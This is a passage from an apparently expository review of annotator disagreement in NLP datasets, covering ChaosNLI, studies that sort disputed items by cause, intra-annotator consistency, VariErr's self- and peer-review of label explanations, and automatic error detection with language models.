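Because the researchers chose disputed items, disagreement is more common in their dataset than in SNLI and MNLI as a whole. The items whose majority label changed make up only 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of MNLI's. In a pilot, the researchers also collected 50 labels each for 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The new annotators disagreed on some of these too, but much less than on the disputed items. Entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same label and rises as the labels spread more evenly, averaged 0.31 for these items and 0.80 for the disputed SNLI items.

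A third part of ChaosNLI avoids this problem because it covers an entire development set of 1,532 items. Annotators read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained the ending. Items tended to draw either near-agreement or a near-even split. This pattern fits a mix of clear and doubtful items, which both the coin-flip model and the two-readings view predict, better than it fits a constant error rate across all items.

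### Grouping the annotators

The coin-flip model fails if the same people repeatedly end up on the same side. In *Parting Crowds*, Kairam and Heer (2016) looked for this by clustering workers according to how they marked entities, such as people and places, in Wikipedia articles and tweets. The resulting subgroups differed systematically, and the experts' labels did not fall within any single subgroup. Workers guessing independently would not have shared such patterns.

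Kairam and Heer describe the subgroups' interpretations as "divergent, but valid". The clustering supports the claim that they diverge, but their validity is a judgement about the task, since workers who all misread an instruction in the same way would also form a subgroup. *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations* argues for more caution about trusting crowds. It treats many tasks as subjective, but argues that some items have only one acceptable answer and that some divergent labels are bad. Acceptable variation lies between these cases, and someone has to decide its limits.

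Patterns across items can also distinguish kinds of disagreement that produce similar totals. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) separates two such patterns. For some passages, the same alternative emotions keep recurring, which looks like competing readings of the passage. In other cases, annotators differ in which emotions they will assign together, which is a difference in where they draw the boundaries between labels. The study also identifies missing or unusually thin annotation as a source of apparent disagreement that does not reflect any reading of the text.

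### Sorting disputed items by cause

Another approach is to read the disputed texts and work out what divided people. One MNLI item comes from a conversation about an unnamed place, probably a stadium. The speaker complains that it isn't large enough and recalls that about 40,000 people "squeezed" in when Ryan struck out his five-thousandth player. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of the original annotators chose entailment, two chose contradiction and nobody chose neutral.

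Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, attribute the disagreement to the word "many". On one reading, it means many for a stadium. The speaker thinks the place is too small and people had to squeeze in, so it doesn't hold many, and the hypothesis follows. On the other, it means many people in the ordinary sense, and forty thousand people is many in that sense, so the hypothesis is false. The sentence doesn't settle which comparison to make, and a standard definition of the three labels wouldn't either. Both answers are therefore interpretations in the sense used here, provided the annotators reasoned this way. But an annotator who overlooked the "n't" could have reached either label by mistake.

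Jiang and de Marneffe sorted 510 disputed items into ten such causes, grouped by whether they lay in the sentence, the task's guidelines or the annotators' behaviour. One of them developed the scheme on 400 ChaosNLI items and found no cause for 11, most of which had high agreement anyway. Both then labelled 110 more, including 60 on which no label had a majority, and their agreement was 0.69 (Krippendorff's alpha). The shares below come from adding up their finer categories.

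| Where the cause lies | Example | 389 items used to develop the scheme | 110 later items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the sentences | What "many" is compared with | 63% | 65% |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Whether two phrases refer to the same person | 18% | 20% |
| Annotators' behaviour | Accepting a small addition to the premise | 14% | 5% |
| More than one of these | | 5% | 9% |

Besides sentences with two readings, the top row includes inferences that are likely but not certain, which are its largest category in the first batch (29% of the items). In one, a speaker says "It's absurd but I can't help it", Sir James nods, and annotators judge whether he thinks it's absurd. Of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment and 35 neutral. They may all have understood the scene in the same way and thought it equally likely that he agreed, and differed only over whether "likely" was enough for entailment.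 If so, they might all have chosen about the same point on Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider. In the stadium item, by contrast, people who compare 40,000 with different things are judging different claims. Jiang and de Marneffe propose using sliders or written explanations to separate these cases.

They also found that annotators sometimes mostly agree on an item that contains a source of disagreement. For about 18% of the items whose difficulty lay in a word's meaning, at least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label. In one of these items, the premise is that technological advances come in waves, and the hypothesis is that advances in electronics do. Strictly, electronics could be an exception, but 82 annotators chose entailment.

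A bias that nearly everyone shares also produces near-unanimous labels. In another item, the premise is that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report", although the premise mentions no report. Ninety-seven out of 100 people chose entailment. They all made the same error by a strict standard of inference, but they were right if the task is to capture what ordinary readers accept. Their agreement doesn't show which standard to use, and a study that looked only for split labels would miss the item.

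Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, did the same kind of sorting for offensive language. They took 2,574 tweets about covid-19, US elections and Black Lives Matter on which five annotators had not all agreed. A linguist assigned each tweet a main cause of disagreement.

| Main cause | What it covers | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Divisive topics, swearing, threats | 1,699 | 66% |
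| Ambiguity | Sarcasm, metaphor, rhetorical questions, reported speech | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | Missing context, incomplete messages, non-standard language | 360 | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | Clearly wrong labels | 12 | 0.5% |

The tiny share attributed to sloppiness partly reflects the source dataset, whose creators had screened out low-quality workers. It is probably also due to the method, because the linguist knew nothing about the people who had labelled the tweets. A careless label on a tweet about Donald Trump would look like a political opinion. The linguist could recognise carelessness only when the label was absurd, as when someone marked a harmless line about art as offensive.

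The figure for subjectivity is hard to use as evidence for either side. The largest subtype of subjectivity is "Personal Bias", with 729 of the 1,755 tweets in the dataset's test portion. Sandri and colleagues acknowledge that such bias is difficult to identify when the annotators are unknown, so they inferred it from the tweet's topic. The next largest subtype is swearing, as in a tweet predicting that the second wave of covid would "be a bitch". Some people find such language offensive and others hardly notice it. As with mild rudeness in the prank message, a different tolerance for swearing can be an interpretation or a bias depending on what the annotators were asked, and the category mixes the two.

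The scheme puts non-standard language, including dialect, under missing information, on the grounds that annotators who don't speak a variety may misunderstand it. That explains some labels, but the category would also include the label of an annotator who understood "You a fool for that one" and marked it down for its grammar.

About 40% of the tweets had more than one possible cause, and the table includes only the first one. Assigning a cause is itself a subjective annotation task, and a second linguist who labelled 200 of the tweets agreed only moderately with the first linguist (a kappa of 0.59).

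The same feature of a text can cause both annotation errors and differing interpretations. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with enthymemes, arguments that leave a step unstated, in political tweets. When a tweet contains several arguments, annotators disagree partly because the arguments are hard to keep track of and partly because annotators differ over which one is soundest. The tweet's complexity alone doesn't show which of these caused a disagreement.

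### How much the wording explains

In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) argue that NLI researchers should focus on ambiguity in the text. They reason that project managers can fix vague guidelines and that annotators' habits mix real variation with error, whereas ambiguity is in the sentences themselves and would remain even under perfect guidelines. They propose that a system should first detect whether an item is ambiguous, then identify the type of ambiguity, write out a version for each reading, and finally decide what follows from each.

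The proposal works well for the stadium item, because "not many for a stadium" and "not many people" are easy to write out separately. Rewriting items this way can also help show why annotators disagree. If they split on the original sentence but agree on each rewritten version, the wording caused the split. If they still split on the rewritten versions, the cause was something about the annotators or the task.

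Ambiguous language explains other items less well. In one of Jayaweera and Dorr's examples, the premise is that an organisation hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people when a new building opens, and the hypothesis is that it already has a waiting list. They attribute the disagreement to the language, not to the annotators' backgrounds. But no word in the premise has two relevant senses, and readers have to judge from experience whether there is a waiting list. Jayaweera and Dorr admit that no established method separates disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by vague guidelines or annotator behaviour.

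Some properties of a sentence can be identified without asking anyone what it means. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) examines words such as "no", "few", "most" and "only", which change the inferences a sentence permits. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", so "dogs" can be replaced with a more general word. "No dogs bark" permits only a more specific word, since it implies "No puppies bark" but not "No animals bark". Annotators who miss this reversal will give an answer that is logically wrong, regardless of how others label the item. If such mistakes caused much of the disagreement in NLI, that disagreement should be concentrated in hypotheses containing these words.

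Choi used a program to find the words in ChaosNLI's 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items, then compared the 555 hypotheses that contained them with the 2,558 that did not. Hypotheses with the words attracted more disagreement. When one hypothesis was drawn at random from each group, the one with such a word had the higher entropy about 64% of the time. Part of that gap arose because MNLI has both more of these words and more disagreement. After Choi adjusted for the dataset and for sentence length and complexity, the difference was about 0.03 bits on a scale from 0 to 1.585. The program also made mistakes, which Choi calculated could, in the worst case, account for most of the unadjusted effect.

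The type of sentence explained between 3.3% and 3.6% of the variation in disagreement from item to item, and twenty grammatical features together explained about 5%. Both figures are low, but they might be higher for NLI in general, because ChaosNLI leaves out most of the items on which people agreed and so has less variation to explain.

The kind of disagreement hardly differed either. Choi used 498 items for which annotators had explained their labels and later reviewed them. Among items with conflicting labels, annotators later judged at least one label to be an error in 33% of those without the logical words and 40% of those with them, a difference that could be due to chance. (Both figures are far above the 0.5% that Sandri and colleagues attributed to sloppiness, though the task and method differed.) Explanations that appealed to logical structure were about equally common in the two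 groups.

These results make it unlikely that confusion over logical words causes much of the disagreement in ChaosNLI, but they don't measure how often people get the logic wrong. If nearly all annotators ignored the reversal in "No dogs bark", they would give the same wrong label, and the item's entropy would be close to zero.

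## The same annotator asked twice

An even split, like the one over the parachutist, can occur because annotators interpret the item in two different ways or because they are guessing. Asking the same annotators again helps to show which, because those with a settled interpretation should repeat their labels, while about half of those who guessed should switch.

Intra-annotator agreement is the rate at which an annotator gives the same item the same label on two occasions. It is most informative when compared with the rate at which different annotators agree. Suppose 60% of people call the prank message offensive. Two people picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If everyone has a settled view, they will repeat their own earlier label every time. But if each person has a 60% chance of saying "offensive" whenever they are asked, they will repeat their earlier label only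 52% of the time too. If annotators agree with themselves more often than with each other, that is therefore evidence of lasting differences between people, whether biases or interpretations.

Researchers seldom ask the same annotator to label the same items twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement, over half of them on machine translation. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) mentions that repeating the labelling takes time and money, and that the extra work can make annotators more careless. But *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) acknowledges that without repeated labels, a statistical model cannot separate a person's inconsistency from other unexplained variation.

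### The reliability-stability matrix

Abercrombie and colleagues propose a matrix that combines agreement between people, which they call "reliability", and agreement with oneself, which they call "stability". They suggest a likely cause for each combination.

| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **People repeat their own labels** | Varied perspectives on a subjective item | A straightforward item and good annotation |
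| **People change their own labels** | An ambiguous or difficult item, or poor annotation | Systematic errors, or a change in values |

They reason that people who keep their labels but differ from one another probably hold different views, which may be equally valid. People who contradict both themselves and one another are probably facing an unclear item or not paying attention. It should be rare for people to change their own labels and still agree with each other, unless something shifts everyone's opinion at once, as the #MeToo movement might have done.

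The matrix has no category for bias. If three annotators penalise a dialect, two do not, and all five repeat their labels, the matrix classes the item as subjective. If all five penalise the dialect, it classes the item as straightforward. So the matrix could, at best, separate stable disagreement from confusion.

To test this, Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items from each of four datasets, all items on which the original annotators had disagreed. They recruited native English speakers in the United States through a crowdwork website and asked them to label the items twice, two weeks apart. Thirty people began and 16 finished, and those who dropped out may have been less careful than those who stayed. The two social tasks were to judge whether a text is offensive and to judge whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective. The two linguistic tasks were natural language inference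 (NLI) and deciding whether an expression refers to anything (the "it" in "it's broken" does, but the "it" in "it's raining" does not).

| Task | Matched each other | Matched themselves | Subjective items | Ambiguous items | Straightforward items | Error or value change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% | 18% | 30% | 38% | 14% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 10% | 46% | 38% | 6% |
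| NLI | 58.6% | 72.6% | 20% | 48% | 28% | 4% |
| Reference | 76.2% | 80.5% | 10% | 22% | 56% | 12% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 14.5% | 36.5% | 40% | 9% |

The last four columns give the share of items in each cell of the matrix. These shares depend on where the researchers drew the line between high and low agreement.

People changed about a quarter of their own labels. Individual rates of self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless workers do not explain the changes. An earlier study of hate speech led by Abercrombie found almost the same average self-agreement, 74.5%, over a similar interval.

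Much of the disagreement between annotators could therefore come from individuals' own inconsistency. On the offence task, two people labelled the same item differently 31.7% of the time, and one person labelled it differently on the two occasions 25.6% of the time. As a rough model, suppose everyone has a settled label for each item but departs from it at random 15% of the time. That would produce the observed self-agreement. To produce the observed agreement between people, two people's settled labels would need to differ on only about one item in eight, even though the researchers had picked these items because annotators disagreed about them.

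Abercrombie and colleagues had expected people to be more stable on the social tasks than on the linguistic ones, because researchers usually consider social tasks more subjective. The results did not fit this pattern. NLI, supposedly an objective task, had the widest gap between self-agreement and agreement with others, at 14 percentage points. The raw percentages are not fully comparable, because the offence and reference tasks had two labels and the others had three, and a chance match is less likely with three labels than with two.

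### The failed validation

The researchers also checked their interpretation of the matrix's cells. Two postdoctoral researchers in the field read the instructions and items and classed each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the interpretation is correct, annotators should repeat their labels more often on subjective items than on ambiguous ones.

The two experts often disagreed on the classes. Their kappa was 0.47 for NLI, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for reference, where agreement was close to chance. They settled their differences by discussion with a third researcher, but the final classes did not predict how much people agreed with each other or with themselves (p = 0.26). Abercrombie and colleagues accept that the experiment failed to validate their theory that the matrix can separate subjectivity from ambiguity.

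This result does not support the matrix, but it does not show that the matrix is wrong, because the experts' classes were a poor standard and the agreement scores for individual items were imprecise. Each item's self-agreement score came from only 16 people. If every item had the same true rate of 74%, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with the observed 16.3. Chance could therefore have put many items in the wrong cell.

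### Why people change their labels

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), two annotators who scored texts a second time agreed more with each other than with their own earlier scores. Three annotators first scored 1,000 texts from 0 (completely objective) to 100 (completely subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. The researchers had chosen 220 of these because one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and added 30 less disputed texts as controls. In the first round, the correlations between annotators on the 250 texts were all between −0.24 and 0.24. In the second round, the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, and at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores.

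The two annotators may not have reached a shared view. Texts chosen for extreme disagreement will include many that someone gave an unusual score by chance. Such a score is unlikely to recur, so agreement would rise in the second round even if nobody had learned anything. On the full 1,000 texts, the same two annotators' scores had correlated at 0.627 from the start. The new scores were also not clearly closer to a common standard, since a fourth annotator's scores correlated with them at only 0.420 and 0.403.

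The change is evidence against both a settled interpretation and a fixed bias as the main cause of these two annotators' original disagreements, because either would have made them disagree again. The third annotator, who did not take part in the second round, might have been different. That person had given a score of 0 to 391 of the 1,000 texts and a score of 100 to 234, a habit that could well have lasted.

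One returning annotator suggested a reason for the changes. They felt that after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and had scored the next texts lower. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect could create disagreements that would disappear when the order changed.

Both annotators recognised some texts after four months but could not remember their scores. Memory is a bigger problem over shorter intervals, because people who recall a label may repeat it without judging the item again. Most of the earlier papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed either repeated items within a single session or did not give the interval. Two that compared intervals found that consistency fell as the gap grew, one over minutes to days and the other over a week to a month. Longer gaps reduce the effect of memory but give people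 more time to change their minds.

Annotators may change their labels because they have learned something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, spent two weeks on about 174 others, and then labelled the first 30 again. Self-agreement averaged 0.442 (Krippendorff's alpha), compared with 0.319 between people in the first round and 0.327 in the second. The total number of labels hardly changed, but uses of the technique "liking" fell by 25% and uses of "labeling" rose by 46%. The most common substitution was from "liking" to "labeling". Random slips would tend to cancel out, so this looks more like annotators learning a distinction, but a considered change of mind lowers the agreement score just as a slip does.

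An annotator's threshold can also drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators gave the same label as before on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. One of them labelled 5.6% of items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% of comparable items in a batch labelled on a different day.

### Two readings in one person

An annotator may be more consistent about some parts of an annotation than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". Shvets annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Across the myths, the kappa between versions was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. Shvets invented the scheme, so unfamiliarity with it cannot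 explain the difference.

In two of the myths, the label changes followed a pattern, with the same function often beginning one step earlier or later in another version. For *Inanna's Descent*, Shvets counted 30 such shifts, compared with 12 expected by chance. Only 8 functions began in the same place, close to the 6.3 expected by chance. The reader seems to have followed much the same sequence of functions each time but been unsure where one ended and the next began. This evidence comes from one person, and Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it. The scheme also named the functions without defining them, which left more room for reinterpretation than most guidelines do.

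Someone who hesitates in this way may think both labels are defensible. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports that when annotators saw ambiguous sentences with possible interpretations, 93.7% on average accepted all the true ones. They also accepted 46.7% of the false alternatives, so some of this agreement may reflect a general willingness to say yes. Still, a person who knows that "a fool for that" can be a jeer or a compliment might choose one label this week and the other two weeks later. The change would show that the annotator has no settled reading of a message that can be read both ways.

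People also answer questions they have no opinion about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over months. An annotator with no opinion and one torn between two readings can produce the same unstable labels. Asking how strongly people hold a view may help tell them apart. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers three days apart. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

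### What stable labels have in common

Larger datasets give stronger evidence that some differences between annotators persist. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, studied 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, some of which annotators had labelled twice. Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Their self-agreement was 0.590 and 0.760 (Krippendorff's alpha), but agreement between annotators was only 0.344. If the two had read the tweets the same way and differed only through inconsistency, a standard approximation would put their agreement near √(0.590 × 0.760), or 0.67, so inconsistency alone cannot explain the low agreement between annotators.

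Evkoski, Ljubešić and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of topics and hate speech in retweet network communities*, found a smaller gap among ten trained annotators of Slovenian tweets. Alpha was 0.79 for annotators' agreement with themselves and 0.60 for their agreement with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were in meaning. Agreement between them was only 0.329, yet no repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, even with the order of the responses reversed. Allowing a one-point change makes this a lenient test of stability.

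Mozetič and colleagues recommend excluding annotators with low self-agreement. The main annotator of the Spanish tweets, for example, labelled 40,116 of them twice and had a self-agreement score of only 0.244. Checking self-agreement is a sensible way to find careless work, but excluding annotators on that basis could also remove someone who was learning or torn between two readings. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores annotators' reliability by combining their agreement with themselves and with others, though a consistently prejudiced annotator could still score well.

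Annotators who label consistently may still not be answering the intended question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". That person may give the same labels each time.

In a similar case from the Estonian study, Gailit and colleagues had GPT-5 score all 1,000 texts three times. The runs correlated at about 0.98, far higher than either person's agreement with their own earlier scores. Yet GPT-5 rated news stories full of quotations as much more subjective than the human annotators did, apparently because it counted the quoted opinions. The prompt defined a subjective text as one that expresses its author's opinions, so by that standard these scores were biased. If the prompt had asked about any opinion in the text, the same scores could have been a reasonable interpretation.

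## Annotators explain and review their labels

An annotator who repeats a label two weeks later still hasn't explained it. Someone who twice calls the prank message offensive may have pictured a jeering stranger both times, or disliked the grammar both times. Researchers can ask annotators to write down why they chose a label, then ask them and their colleagues to judge the reason later. If the annotator then rejects the reason, the label was an error. If the annotator and others still accept it, the label may reflect a differing interpretation, provided the task allows that reading.

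### VariErr's two rounds

Weber-Genzel and colleagues followed this procedure to build VariErr, an NLI dataset of 500 items drawn at random from the disputed MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Four annotators (the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics) gave each item one or more of the three labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could also answer "I don't know". After the researchers set aside the 331 "I don't know" answers, 1,933 label-explanation pairs remained.

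At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the label-explanation pairs for each item, including their own, with no names attached. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgements. A pair passes self-review if its author says yes, and peer review if at least two of the other three annotators do.

In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts printed in advance) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. The hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

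| Label | Explanation | Author on review | Peers who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | Rejected | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The text gives only the lowest price | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | The text does not give the maximum price | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5" | Rejected | 2 of 3 |

The entailment label is clearly an error. The contradiction label is harder to classify. The annotator who chose it had apparently mistaken the lowest price for the usual one and later rejected the label, but two other annotators found the reasoning acceptable, perhaps because $5 seems absurd for something that can cost 5 cents. Weber-Genzel and colleagues go by annotators' judgments of their own labels, so they count both labels as errors and keep only "neutral".

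Their rule counts a label on an item as an error if none of the explanations for it passes self-review. One annotator who validates their own explanation can therefore keep a label from being counted as an error, even if everyone else who gave that label has withdrawn it. An annotator who answers "I don't know" about their own explanation has not validated it, so the errors may include some labels that annotators doubted but did not reject.

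### What the review removed

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between the labels that different annotators gave the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance expected if labels were assigned at random. On this scale, as on kappa's, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Because annotators could choose several labels, the distance compares sets of labels. It is 0 for identical sets, 1 for sets with nothing in common, and two-thirds for "neutral" against "neutral or contradiction".

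| | Before review | After self-review | After peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations kept | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, summed over the items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (α) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators disagreed 65% as much as chance would predict before self-review and 50% as much after it. Some of the disagreement was error, but much of the disagreement remained. In one item that kept two labels after both reviews, Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. Three of the four judges accepted "entailment", and the same three also accepted "neutral" on the grounds that the head might be another man's.

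Of the 878 labels, 129 (14.7%) failed self-review. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that 188 items, 37.6% of the total, were "self-identified as errors". By their own definition that cannot be right, because 129 wrong labels can belong to at most 129 items, or 26% of the total. Annotators did not validate 221 of their own explanations, and the 188 are probably the items with at least one of these. Many of those items would still have kept the label, because another annotator's explanation for it survived. The share of items with an erroneous label would presumably be lower in ordinary NLI data, which contains fewer disputed items.

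The rise in agreement is also weaker evidence of error than it may suggest, because the review deletes labels without replacing them. In the newspaper item, only the two annotators who chose "neutral" still have a label, and they agree. Peer review deletes the labels that most colleagues reject, which would tend to raise agreement even if every deleted label were a sound minority reading, so the rise to 0.50 is better evidence of error than the rise to 0.69.

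Annotators were also less likely to withdraw "neutral" than the other labels. They failed to validate 6% of their own explanations for it, compared with 16% for "entailment" and 18% for "contradiction". They may make fewer mistakes when they choose "neutral". But it is also the easiest label to defend, because an annotator only has to point to something the premise leaves out, so a review of reasons may favour it.

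### Conformity and outvoted readings

The annotators reviewed their own explanations alongside everyone else's. Someone who withdrew a label may have noticed a mistake, been persuaded by a better argument, or yielded because no one else agreed. Leaving out names removes some of the social pressure of a live discussion, but annotators could still see how many explanations supported each label. VariErr has no comparison group that reviewed only its own explanations, so it is unknown how many of the 129 labels counted as errors would otherwise have remained valid.

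Experts drift towards what they are shown. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) asked trained students to mark the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student corrected another student's draft, and two more each corrected a draft from a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. None of them knew where the draft came from. One parser's output matched the corrected version on 82.3% of words when the reviewer had started from a student's draft, and on 89.2% when the reviewer had started from that parser's draft. Reviewers had also let through parser mistakes that they would not have made themselves. A fifth student, comparing the results blind, preferred the version based on a student's draft in 57% to 64% of the disagreements, depending on the kind of mark.

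That experiment tested reviewers who saw a single draft, whereas VariErr's reviewers saw rival labels side by side. If the effect carries over, it would make them too willing to accept the explanations they read. Conformity would have the opposite effect on an annotator who disagreed with all the others, leading them to give up a defensible label. Both effects could be present in VariErr without being visible in the totals.

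Another problem with peer review is that it can leave the judges evenly divided. One item describes "students of human misery" who "can savor its underlying sadness", and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 2 chose entailment because savouring implies delight, while annotators 1 and 3 chose neutral. On review, annotator 1 rejected their own explanation and accepted annotator 2's. That left annotators 1 and 2 for entailment and annotators 3 and 4 for neutral.

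Entailment nevertheless failed peer review. Annotators' votes on their own explanations do not count, so it had the support of only one peer in three. "Neutral" passed because annotators 3 and 4 still accepted an explanation that annotator 1 had written and since abandoned. Without that explanation, both labels would have failed. Self-review keeps both labels, which more fairly records the two-to-two split over the word "savor".

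Letting annotators decide whether their own labels are valid protects minority readings, but also any reading an annotator stubbornly defends. Other annotators can provide a check on this only if they don't share that annotator's habits, and VariErr's four annotators had much the same training.

### Reviewing labels for toxic language

In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators carried out a similar review of Reddit comments. Three experts first answered a series of questions about what each English comment implied, such as whom it was about and whether it attributed bad behaviour or a bad quality to them. They then reviewed their answers alongside their colleagues', corrected their mistakes and sorted the remaining disagreements.

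One of Schouten and colleagues' categories, "orthogonal" answers, has no equivalent in VariErr. It covers cases where annotators pick out different things in a comment without disagreeing about any of them. One commenter wondered whether the 2023 earthquake was God punishing Turkey for its president's turn to Islam. Annotators had to give the comment's main implication. One recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, another that President Erdoğan behaved badly, and a third that his government did. On reflection, the annotators agreed that all three answers were correct.

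All three annotators had originally given the same answer for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected errors and set aside orthogonal answers, no disagreement remained on at least 72% of the comments on every question. They classed most of the rest as "subjective", meaning that the annotators still disagreed but recognised that the other answer was based on a valid understanding of the comment. Annotators rarely thought a colleague's reading was plainly wrong.

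The result covers only 47 of 499 English comments. Schouten and colleagues analyzed only comments on which the annotators agreed about the opening questions, including whether the comment might be toxic. Prejudice is most likely to show in that first decision, on which the English annotators had low agreement (a kappa of 0.35).

A cheaper way to collect reasons is to have annotators highlight the words that led them to a label. HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, includes highlights from three crowdworkers per post. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses them to study posts on which the workers split between "hate speech" and "offensive". For each pair of workers who chose different labels, it divides the number of words both highlighted by the number that either highlighted. The ratio was at least 0.5 for 58% of the pairs, and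 some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The average ratio was about the same for workers who chose different labels (0.586) as for workers who chose the same label (0.568).

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that people who mark the same words but choose different labels have not misread the post, and more likely differ over where offence becomes hate. The matching highlights are reasonable evidence against inattentive reading, but a worker who read carefully and then clicked the wrong label would produce the same highlights. They accept that with three workers per post they cannot separate different thresholds from noise. Highlights also do not show why someone marked a word. Two people may both mark "fool" in the prank message, one reading it as a jeer and the other as a friend going slightly too far.

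### Finding errors automatically

Reviewing 500 items took each VariErr annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 hours for the first round. If software could pick out the labels that annotators would withdraw, projects could skip the second round or review only the doubtful labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this by using several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is higher when the true errors are near the top. A random order scores 14.7.

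One family of methods trains a small language model on the labels and tracks how quickly it learns each one, on the assumption that a label is likely to be wrong if the model keeps assigning it a low probability. In another method, GPT-4 read the annotators' explanations and estimated the probability that each one made sense. The researchers also tried simply counting how many people had chosen a label or approved its explanations.

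*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) later replaced the annotators in both rounds with language models. Four open models wrote explanations for every label they judged defensible, then scored the explanations.

| Basis for the ranking | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Best method based on training a model | 22.8 | 24 |
| EVADE, best model and setting | 26.8 | 31 |
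| GPT-4 reading the annotators' explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Number of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers who chose the label | 32.5 | 35 |
| Number of VariErr's four annotators who chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| Number of approvals from peers | 46.5 | 47 |

In EVADE, the models judged explanations they had written themselves, whereas GPT-4 judged explanations written by people, so EVADE's lower score doesn't show that detection got worse after 2024. All these models are now well behind the best available, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems could do.

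Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most likely to be errors, 54 were not errors, and at least 43 of those came from items with more than one valid label. Most of its false alarms were therefore cases of valid variation. VariErr was built to test whether methods can tell such variation from error. Counting votes has the same weakness, because valid minority readings get few votes, as errors do. The best result, 50.4, still came from ranking labels by the number of annotators who chose them and breaking ties with a method based on training.

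EVADE's models had the opposite fault when writing explanations. Three of the four explained all three labels on nearly every item, whereas people had defended 1.76 on average. The models also scored explanations more strictly when they could compare them. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave its explanations an average validity of 0.85 when it scored them one at a time and 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for the item together. Language models face no social pressure from colleagues, so seeing the alternatives can lower scores even without that pressure. The same may be true of people, in which case some of VariErr's withdrawals reflect better-informed judgement.

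Zuo and colleagues also checked whether removing errors makes the data more useful. They trained two small models on VariErr's labels and compared the models' predictions on other items with the spread of ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn made the fit worse, with the divergence between predicted and actual spread rising from about 0.17 to 0.25 for both models.

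This doesn't mean that the withdrawn labels were right, because a misreading that tempts one trained annotator may also tempt twenty crowdworkers.

### What the reasons have in common

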